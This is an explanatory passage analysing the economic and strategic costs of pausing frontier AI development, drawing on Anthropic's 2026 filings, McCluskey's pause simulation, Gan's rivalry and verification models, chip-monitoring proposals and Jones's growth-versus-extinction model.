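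### Why rising revenue does not make a pause free

Both companies earned more during these months than they had a year earlier, but the pauses may still have cost them money, because revenue might have risen further without them. For example, if a developer's quarterly revenue rises from $10 billion to $14 billion during a pause but would have risen to $15 billion without it, the pause costs the developer $1 billion in revenue that quarter.

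Revenue also responds late to a pause. Customers in August were paying for models that developers had trained months before, on chips ordered earlier still. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. A training pause would not immediately stop those customers from using Claude more, but it might later if rivals' models improved and Anthropic's did not.

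Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter isn't evidence of a costly pause either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) blames several models that customers disliked, concerns over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and competition from OpenAI's Astra. It also mentions claims that people use AI less in summer. Any of these could hide the effect of losing a few weeks of training.

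Pausing could even raise revenue for a while. The accounts Anthropic published in October, before selling shares to the public, make it possible to estimate by how much. Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the last two rows below.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
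| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

At most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill in 2026 went to serving customers, and about two-thirds went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and told investors that customers consistently want more than it can supply. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80. If it had moved a tenth of the development compute to serving customers and earned the same return, its revenue would have been about $4 billion higher over the six months.

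That figure is probably too high, because customers still waiting may be willing to pay less than those already served, and some of the compute in the last row already supports the company's ordinary work. But it shows why a good quarter could follow a pause, since the developer sells more of what it has now, even though it will have less to sell later.

### Fixed bills and the risks Anthropic disclosed

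A pause that left chips idle would be expensive immediately, because developers must pay for much of their compute whether they use it or not. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80 per cent of which it could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. Customers have no such obligation, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could put great pressure on the company's margins if demand slows.

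According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for compute once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. If a pause left a tenth of that capacity idle for six weeks, Anthropic would pay about $430 million for compute it didn't use. That payment would be a transfer to SpaceXAI, and society would lose whatever the idle chips could have done. A pause in training alone need not leave many chips idle while customers are waiting for capacity, since the chips could run inference for them, but a rule that also restricted inference could idle many of them.

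Anthropic could afford a six-week delay. Its operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. Its larger worry is competition. NDTV reports that Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plans to have AI build better AI and claims it will lose to its rivals if it can't. If he is right, even a short wait before using new models for research would affect the part of the business Anthropic most depends on.

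These warnings are weak evidence about how large the cost would be. Companies list everything that might go wrong because investors can sue over undisclosed risks, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone and would do no more by itself than let in outside evaluators. But Anthropic had already delayed its next pretraining run without waiting for anyone else, so it evidently thought that delay was worth the cost.

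### Share prices around the September calls

Share prices could in principle show the cost of a slowdown before it happens, because investors pay for expected future profits. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk quickly supported it. Later that month the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chipmakers' shares stood 19 per cent below its 22 June peak. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that the debate had helped end a tentative recovery.

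Most of that 19 per cent fall could be unrelated to the debate. The peak came almost 12 weeks before the essay, and the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had already fallen 11 per cent between early June and late July. The yield on ten-year American government bonds had risen above 5 per cent for the first time since 2007, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. Cheaper Chinese models were competing for customers, local governments were blocking data centres, and some investors doubted that AI spending would ever pay for itself.

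The usual way to isolate the effect of one piece of news is to measure how prices moved in the hours after it. But 12 September was a Saturday, so trading on American exchanges could not begin until Monday. Monday's prices would also have reflected Altman's statement to *Fortune* magazine, on the same Saturday, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the investment firm Ameriprise, called that decision "the warning shot". He also expected slower AI development to reduce spending on data centres and the profits of all their suppliers.

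Even a clean measurement would be hard to interpret, because a share price reflects both how likely investors think a slowdown is and how much they think it would cost. If they expected a slowdown to halve the value of chipmakers but gave it a one-in-ten chance, the shares would fall by only 5 per cent. President Trump and the Chinese government both rejected Amodei's proposal, so investors had reason to think a slowdown unlikely, and a small fall in share prices could be consistent with a costly one. A large fall would not measure the loss to society either, since lower profits for chipmakers could partly mean lower prices for chip buyers.

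Lost investment might matter more to the United States than share prices. Bloomberg Economics, cited by NDTV, estimates that AI-related investment accounted for about half of the American economy's roughly 2 per cent growth over the past year. That half is 1 per cent of the economy, or about $300 billion. If a slowdown stopped that investment from growing, the country could miss out on a similar amount of output the following year, minus whatever the same money and workers produced elsewhere.

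Anthropic's own shares offer a second test. They had been trading for only 11 days when Amodei announced the pretraining delay, and they rose about 7 per cent that morning. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced funds that copy those indexes to buy. The author admits that he can't tell how much of the rise came from the announcement, but concludes that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost. That conclusion doesn't follow, because index buying could have raised the price by 9 per cent while the delay lowered it by 2. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about a delay of more than a month, so the share price might have reflected its cost since the first day of trading.

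### McCluskey's simulation of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a simulation of a much larger pause in May 2026. He ran it because he was worried about his own shares and wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his main scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 per cent and AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed. Some of the unused compute goes to customers at lower prices. He expects robotics to continue almost as before because he thinks AI is already nearly capable enough for it.

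McCluskey's model predicts that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8 per cent. It also estimates the present value of forgone AI revenue up to 2040 at $112 trillion, with revenue from later years discounted. McCluskey calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary, and he published the results of changing them.

| Assumption | Values tried | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
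|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | 1, 2 or 4 years | 27.5, 27.8 or 29.6% |
| Speed of AI progress afterwards, compared with no regulation | 75, 50 or 30% | 24.5, 27.8 or 30.3% |
| Yearly growth in available compute | 40%, 63% slowing to 40%, or 80% | 24.1, 27.8 or 30.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs | 25, 50 or 80% | 22.2, 27.8 or 31.2% |
| Importance of AI to economic growth, from 0 to 1 | 0.4, 0.7 or 0.95 | 22.5, 27.8 or 31.8% |

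The length of the pause matters much less than *m*, the previous section's assumption about how much value needs new training runs. Making the pause four times as long adds 2.1 percentage points to the fall, while varying *m* changes the result by nine points. McCluskey's yearly revenue figures suggest a reason.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | AI revenue with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
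| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $0.91 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion |
| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | $26.0 trillion |

In the first year of the pause, revenue falls by 2 per cent instead of growing by 63 per cent. It grows by about 33 per cent in 2029, while the pause is still in force, and by about 38 per cent in 2030, after it ends. At those rates, replacing a year of regulated development with another year of pause would lower revenue by only about 3 per cent. In the model, a severe first year is followed by a long period of slow growth, and the pause's official end date makes little difference to either.

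Growth stays slow because McCluskey assumes that governments regulate AI after the pause and halve the speed of its progress. He has revenue growing about 65 per cent as fast as in the baseline every year until 2040. The 27.5 per cent fall for a one-year pause therefore includes the effect of a decade of regulation. His table has no case in which developers return to full speed.

The difference between his two revenue paths adds up to about $543 trillion over the whole period, before discounting. If revenue in the pause path grew at the baseline's yearly rates from 2030 onwards, it would reach about $101 trillion in 2040, and the total loss would be about $326 trillion. By this rough calculation, about 40 per cent of the loss comes from slow progress after the pause. Nearly all the rest comes from starting the 2030s with half the baseline's revenue and never catching up. Companies lose only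 $1.8 trillion during the pause itself.

These sums are enormous because McCluskey assumes that without a pause AI revenue would grow from $350 billion in 2025 to $200 trillion in 2040, nearly seven times the present size of the American economy. The years after 2035 account for 88 per cent of the undiscounted loss. Even with the pause, AI revenue in 2040 is about 74 times what it was in 2025. The baseline also has economic growth rising to 30 per cent a year. McCluskey describes the baseline more as what markets would predict in 2028 than as his own forecast, though he thinks growth could be even faster. Penn Wharton's forecasters expect AI to add a few per cent to the economy over several decades. Under that assumption, the same pause would cost a tiny fraction of his $112 trillion.

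The $350 billion starting point may also count some money twice. Anthropic earned only $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, so the figure must include many other companies. If it includes both a chipmaker's sales to a data-centre company and that company's sales to a developer, it counts some of the same money in both.

His model also produces an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $840 trillion, which is 7.5 times the forgone revenue. This can't be a forecast of share prices, because all the companies in his version of the S&P 500 are worth only $72 trillion before the pause in the same scenario. The 27.8 per cent fall amounts to $20 trillion, of which AI companies and their suppliers lose about $16 trillion. That $16 trillion loss is compatible with $112 trillion of forgone revenue if about 14 per cent of the revenue would have been profit.

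Some of the fall in share prices is brief. Shares in companies outside the AI sectors lose 12 per cent at first, as frightened investors sell and lenders demand their money back, but are down only 0.6 per cent after a year. By then the whole index is down 17.6 per cent, and frontier developers, which recover least, are down 64 per cent. Lower interest rates help share prices. McCluskey expects rates of about 7 per cent in 2029 with a pause and 11 per cent without one, when AI companies would be borrowing heavily. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $51 today at the lower rate and $35 at the higher one.

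McCluskey assumes that governments impose the pause in late 2027 because AI has displaced workers and caused alarming accidents. Yet in his baseline, where governments do nothing, revenue grows smoothly for 13 more years, and no later accident drives away a customer or closes a data centre. If investors expected such trouble, share prices would be lower before the pause, and the announcement would reduce them by less.

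McCluskey doesn't treat these losses as a reason to reject a pause. He predicts they would create moderate political pressure to weaken one, while voters worried about their jobs would push the other way. He thinks he will probably support a pause by the time it is politically feasible, and he was already selling some of his AI shares.

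## Models of rivalry: lost leads, agreements and market power

McCluskey's simulated pause binds every country and every company. In practice some might slow down while others don't, and those that slow down could lose their lead. How much they risk depends on how far ahead they are, how fast their rivals would catch up, and whether the rivals slow down too.

### Estimates of the lead

People usually estimate a lead as the time since the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. In 2026 AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months, and in November Amodei put it at six to 12. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* gives a September estimate from David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He thinks its model is about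 six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers' open models may be closer or further behind.

All three figures are judgements by participants in the debate. If a follower gained a month for every month the leader paused, a six-month pause would more than erase the American lead at the low end of these ranges and halve it at the high end.

The gap in compute looks much wider. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. A follower with so little compute might stay only months behind by learning from the leader, in which case it would have less to learn once the leader stopped.

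### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that are both developing frontier AI, a leader and a follower. The model covers the "takeoff period" in AI Futures Project's example, between fully automated programming and AI that beats top human experts. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Compute doubles every six months.

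The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from learning, or almost 17 in total. If the leader keeps advancing at that same speed, the follower stays six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower's monthly gain falls to about 10 points once it has closed half the gap, and to little more than 3.4 near the end, so it needs 12 months to draw level.

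If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, and u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader halts. In the example, δ is 0.133 and u is 3.9.

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project as inputs, then calculated how much the follower would have to learn from the leader for the two figures to be consistent. In his full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, this learning supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. Nobody has measured this share. If the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months, and the leader would have half as much time to pause.

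A leader could gain more time by making its work harder to copy or by restricting the follower's chips. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan doesn't estimate the cost of either measure.

### When one country slows alone

A leader that pauses and resumes before the follower catches up loses some of its advantage but can still reduce the risk to everyone. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research, because what it learns makes all its later AI systems less dangerous.

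Other ways of slowing down make things worse. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world when the follower keeps racing. The first three columns of figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can then protect everyone. The last column assumes that the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower completes its own takeoff.

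| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI | Chance if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Keeps to 5% capability research and 25% safety research | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
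| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Limits its monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The last two rows correspond to two of AI Futures Project's options for the American government. Without a follower, these options would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 68 and 65 per cent. When the follower is racing, they raise it above 80 per cent, the figure for an open race. Both slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when its models are most capable. This gives the follower time to catch up, so for months there are two very capable and poorly understood AI programmes instead of one. Fixed shares of compute lead to a much lower chance of catastrophe here because they spread the delay over the whole period.

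Gan's result means that the case for late delay depends on what the rival is doing, though it doesn't refute AI Futures Project's reasons for preferring it. The result depends on assumptions that favour speed. In these simulations, the follower never slows in response to the leader, its safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's does at full speed, and the danger ends with the first arrival. If the danger continues after that, the differences between the policies shrink, and racing is no better than a limit on monthly risk.

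Slowing down unilaterally can therefore increase the chance of catastrophe as well as reduce sales and influence. The harm is smallest when the pause is short and includes a lot of safety research, and much larger when a leader slows down without any plan for its rival.

### Why an agreement weakens with time

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other. A 12-month joint pause with safety research gives a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. But an agreement can last longer. The chance falls to 7 per cent with a 24-month joint pause and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month one, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger.

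But each country could cheat, and cheating gets easier the longer the pause lasts. Data centres keep growing during the pause, so the later a follower secretly resumed training, the more compute it would have. Gan calculates that a follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same while both comply, so monitoring only the models would miss this change. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would detect it before the follower caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

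To find out how long an agreement could hold, Gan gives each outcome a value in invented units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. The argument then takes four steps:

1. A cheat that gets caught in time ends up in the race, worth 1.0. One that doesn't gets 3.2. If the chance of being caught is 32 per cent, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement, so it no longer pays.
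2. The chance of being caught depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other and how many months they have to detect cheating. If the time halves, they need twice the monitoring.
3. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, and it won't pay more than that for monitoring.
4. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring only if there are at least 6.9 months in which to respond.

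The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, neither country would think the agreement worthwhile.

| Month of the pause | Months left to answer a secret advance | Monitoring cost for each country | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
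| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Verification is a large part of the burden of such an agreement. Even on the first day, it offsets more than half of what each country gains. It also gives limited protection, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Monitoring deters cheating by making it a poor bet, so a government that likes taking risks might still cheat.

The agreement would last longer, until month 25.5, if the follower also promised to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors could confirm it. The pause would then be safer and therefore worth more to both sides. Halving the price of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8. Cooperation wouldn't fail then, because a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the example's 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much as Gan assumes, the countries would never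 reach an agreement.

A slow response to cheating also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after detecting cheating, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. Rivals with more equal compute also have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and need about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start.

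These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values he assigns to the countries, and the result is sensitive to them. When he replaces the assumed risks with those from his own takeoff simulation, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat believable, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

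He also assumes that overtaking the halted leader is valuable in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that never noticed the cheating. Once ahead, the follower would have no one to learn from, and the leader would still finish the takeoff first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating in this example.

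The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute grows, a pause that freezes only the models gives each side less and less time to react. If compute and research methods both stopped advancing, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's example would stay at 12 months. *AI 2040* includes a five-year pause at the level of top human experts, so its negotiators would have to make monitoring cheaper or limit the growth of compute.

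### Inspectors and chips

Human inspectors may be the easiest form of monitoring to set up. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. Governments could begin without waiting years for engineers to perfect monitoring tools that protect secrets. The drawback is that an inspector who reads a company's messages may learn how it trains its models, and if that knowledge reaches the follower, the lead shrinks. Gan's price for monitoring covers only resources, not this loss.

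Chips are easier to watch than ideas because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could monitor production at these companies or, in the worst case, stop it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), chips that have already been sold are much harder to track than new ones, and missing chips would worsen the problems posed by training spread over many sites and by algorithms that need less hardware.

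In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, three of the group, summarised the plan in Mint. The new chips would run approved models quickly but be impractical for training new ones. Some could have a particular model's weights built into the hardware. Countries would phase out the old chips as production of the new ones grew. The group calls this a "hardwired pause" and thinks it could last ten years or more.

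Customers would keep the models they have, and data centres could keep expanding to serve them. Inference might also become cheaper. Chips built for one model already exist, but few buyers want them because they go out of date with the next release. With no new releases during a long pause, more buyers would find them worthwhile. The plan also allows for internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for openly declared work.

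The plan gives up a decade of new frontier models. The earlier formula for growth that needs new models can be used to estimate how large the loss could be. Suppose AI is worth $100 billion a year now and would grow by 50 per cent a year without the pause, and that half of that growth rate needs new models. By the tenth year AI would be worth about $5.8 trillion a year without the pause and about $760 billion with it, a loss of 87 per cent. If only a fifth of the growth rate needs new models, the loss is about 56 per cent. In both cases, customers would be much better off than today but much worse off than without the pause. A chip with built-in weights would also prevent some of the improvements that a looser pause allows, because nobody could fine-tune the model on it.

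Its authors think cheating would be hard to hide. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Buyers of such expensive equipment leave records, partly because they deduct it from their taxes. But governments would need to count the existing chips and check how owners used them until the new ones arrived, and Fithian said the tools for this were still in development.

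Better algorithms are a more serious difficulty for a pause this long. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that took 100,000 chips would take about 3,700 after three years and about 400 after five, few enough to hide. Such a run would only match Astra, and progress in algorithms would probably slow if researchers couldn't test them at scale. Still, the proposal acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on this rate.

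*Beyond Training* also points out that developers can get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts or use better tools. All of this runs on inference chips. Every gain made this way during a pause reduces both the loss to customers and the protection that the pause was meant to provide.

Some opponents think no treaty would hold. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when it took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with keeping the number low. Eichengreen and his co-authors look at the same history and conclude that an agreement is worth trying. They expect countries to deal with each other repeatedly, so a state tempted to cheat would have to weigh the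 immediate gain against what it would lose if cooperation collapsed. Gan's game covers one round at a time and leaves out this reason to cooperate.

*AI breakout time*, a forum post, uses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as its model instead. That deal limited Iran's equipment and uranium so that making enough material for a bomb would take about a year, long enough for others to respond. The post attributes the deal's collapse mainly to politics unrelated to this design. In an AI agreement, negotiators would fix the time available for a response and base the permitted amount of compute on it, which would address Gan's problem directly.

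### Competing companies at home

Rivalry between companies raises the same question within a single country. Gan applies his takeoff model to three developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each runs its own programme, a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all, and finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market.

He then calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger, measured as cumulative hazard (the monthly chances of catastrophe added up over the takeoff), for a company to accept it. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough, because delay would only postpone their profits by a month. A company acting alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the threshold triples to 0.75 per cent. The fear of losing the market to a rival adds another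 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3 per cent.

| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| One pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set the strength of the contest in the model so that three racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore can't prove that competition is why real companies hurry. Competition for the market explains less of the difference between racing and the common pace if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

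A company that slows down alone achieves little in this model. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. The company gives up a lot for a modest public benefit, which helps explain why Amodei wants other companies to join him.

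Gan counts the companies' final payoffs but leaves out what customers lose by waiting more than four extra years and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so the 69 months are not a recommendation. If China kept racing, a country that followed this rule would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. A strict domestic rule would therefore need either an international agreement or a faster pace.

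Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. In the model, companies that do more safety research respond by racing faster. Even if all three companies in the model raised the share of their compute spent on safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if they also kept to a common pace.

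### Market power and the antitrust suit

An agreement to stop racing can also keep companies from competing. Bellamy told NPR, "Whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share." Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, expected smaller companies to have to sell to a larger rival or close.

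Whether a pause preserves the current ranking of developers depends on whom it binds. If every developer has to stop where it is, a company six months behind stays six months behind. If only those at the frontier have to stop, as the 2023 open letter asked, the rest can catch up and would soon compete with the leaders on price. The leaders would keep the other advantages Frosst describes, because a smaller company with an equally good model still has fewer chips and customers. The proposal for a hardwired pause warns that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

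Higher prices would mostly transfer money from customers to developers. If a freeze let a developer raise a subscription from $20 to $25 a month and 100 million people kept paying, the developer would gain $500 million a month at their expense. Society as a whole would lose mainly because some people would cancel. A pause could therefore enrich the companies that asked for it, which explains some of the suspicion about their motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in China, points out that Anthropic's June warning about self-improving AI came days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares.

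In mid-September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in an American federal court. According to NPR, they accuse the companies of an illegal deal to slow AI development, which they say will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. Competition law treats an agreement between rivals differently from decisions that each company makes alone, so the customers will need to show more than similar public statements. NPR notes that the companies' leaders support a slowdown but don't share a plan for one. The pauses of 2026 also look like separate decisions.

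A formal agreement on pace, which Amodei wants government help with, would be more exposed to antitrust challenges. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that courts should judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. He thinks his model supports treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but says it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The White House accord calls for regular meetings on safety standards, which may raise the same concerns.

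A law that set the pace would avoid the need for a private deal between rivals, though smaller companies would still object if it kept them in their current position. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to a common pace. Small developers would gain the most. In practice, though, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released.

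### What the two governments want

The United States and China have both refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reports. President Trump wrote that fears of AI endangering humanity were overblown and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR. China's government also rejected Amodei's proposal. But Trump did move from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of some models during the summer because of what they could do to computer security, the Washington Free Beacon reports. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill to ban building more computing power for AI.

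Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. She still wants the United States to win the race if it can do so safely, but argues that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might control them both. Her proposal avoids the main drawback of slowing alone, which is that a country gives up its position in the race. But the freeze would require verification, and people in both countries would wait for better models with no fixed end date.

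Amodei wrote that an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival. Gan's example suggests that a useful agreement might need much less than certain detection. But a government would not accept a 32 per cent chance of catching a violation if it believed that one successful violation could end its independence.

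Holliday told Nautilus that the United States could also pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. In Gan's model, a pause of some months would be tolerable if the United States resumed before China caught up. Holliday thought the hardest part might be political will, which could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks began to cripple infrastructure.

Governments that aren't ready to slow down could still make a later slowdown easier. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This would not delay any model or cost customers anything. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds about a year to the life of an agreement, so such preparation could determine whether a long pause is possible.

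## Models that weigh delay against catastrophe

Gan assigned invented values to the outcomes of his agreement game, which is enough to examine whether rivals would keep a promise. But a government deciding how long to delay AI has to compare slower growth and delayed cures with a chance that everyone dies. Some researchers make this comparison in money, using what people will pay to avoid a small chance of death, and others make it in years of life.

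### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asked how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year of use permanently raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones chose 10 per cent, compared with average American growth of about 2 per cent, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He made up the 1 per cent to illustrate the trade-off.

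To compare the two, he needs a price for life. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life (now 6 times yearly consumption) and g is the yearly growth rate. At a 1 per cent risk, people lose the equivalent of 6 per cent of their consumption and gain 10 per cent from growth, so they should continue. At a 2 per cent risk, the loss rises to 12 per cent and exceeds the gain, so they should stop at once.

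As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With a 1 per cent risk, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the number economists use to describe how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

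| γ | Consumption when AI use should stop | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If γ is 2, the benefit of wealth also has a limit. In Jones's units, life at today's consumption is worth 6 and life with unlimited consumption is worth 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth. The largest forecasts of lost revenue should therefore count for much less. Most of the money in McCluskey's simulation would arrive when people were already far richer than they are now.

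Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to gamble. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption. She would gain from the AI even at a 2 per cent yearly risk, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse a 1 per cent risk. This assumes that both get the same growth, which is not guaranteed.

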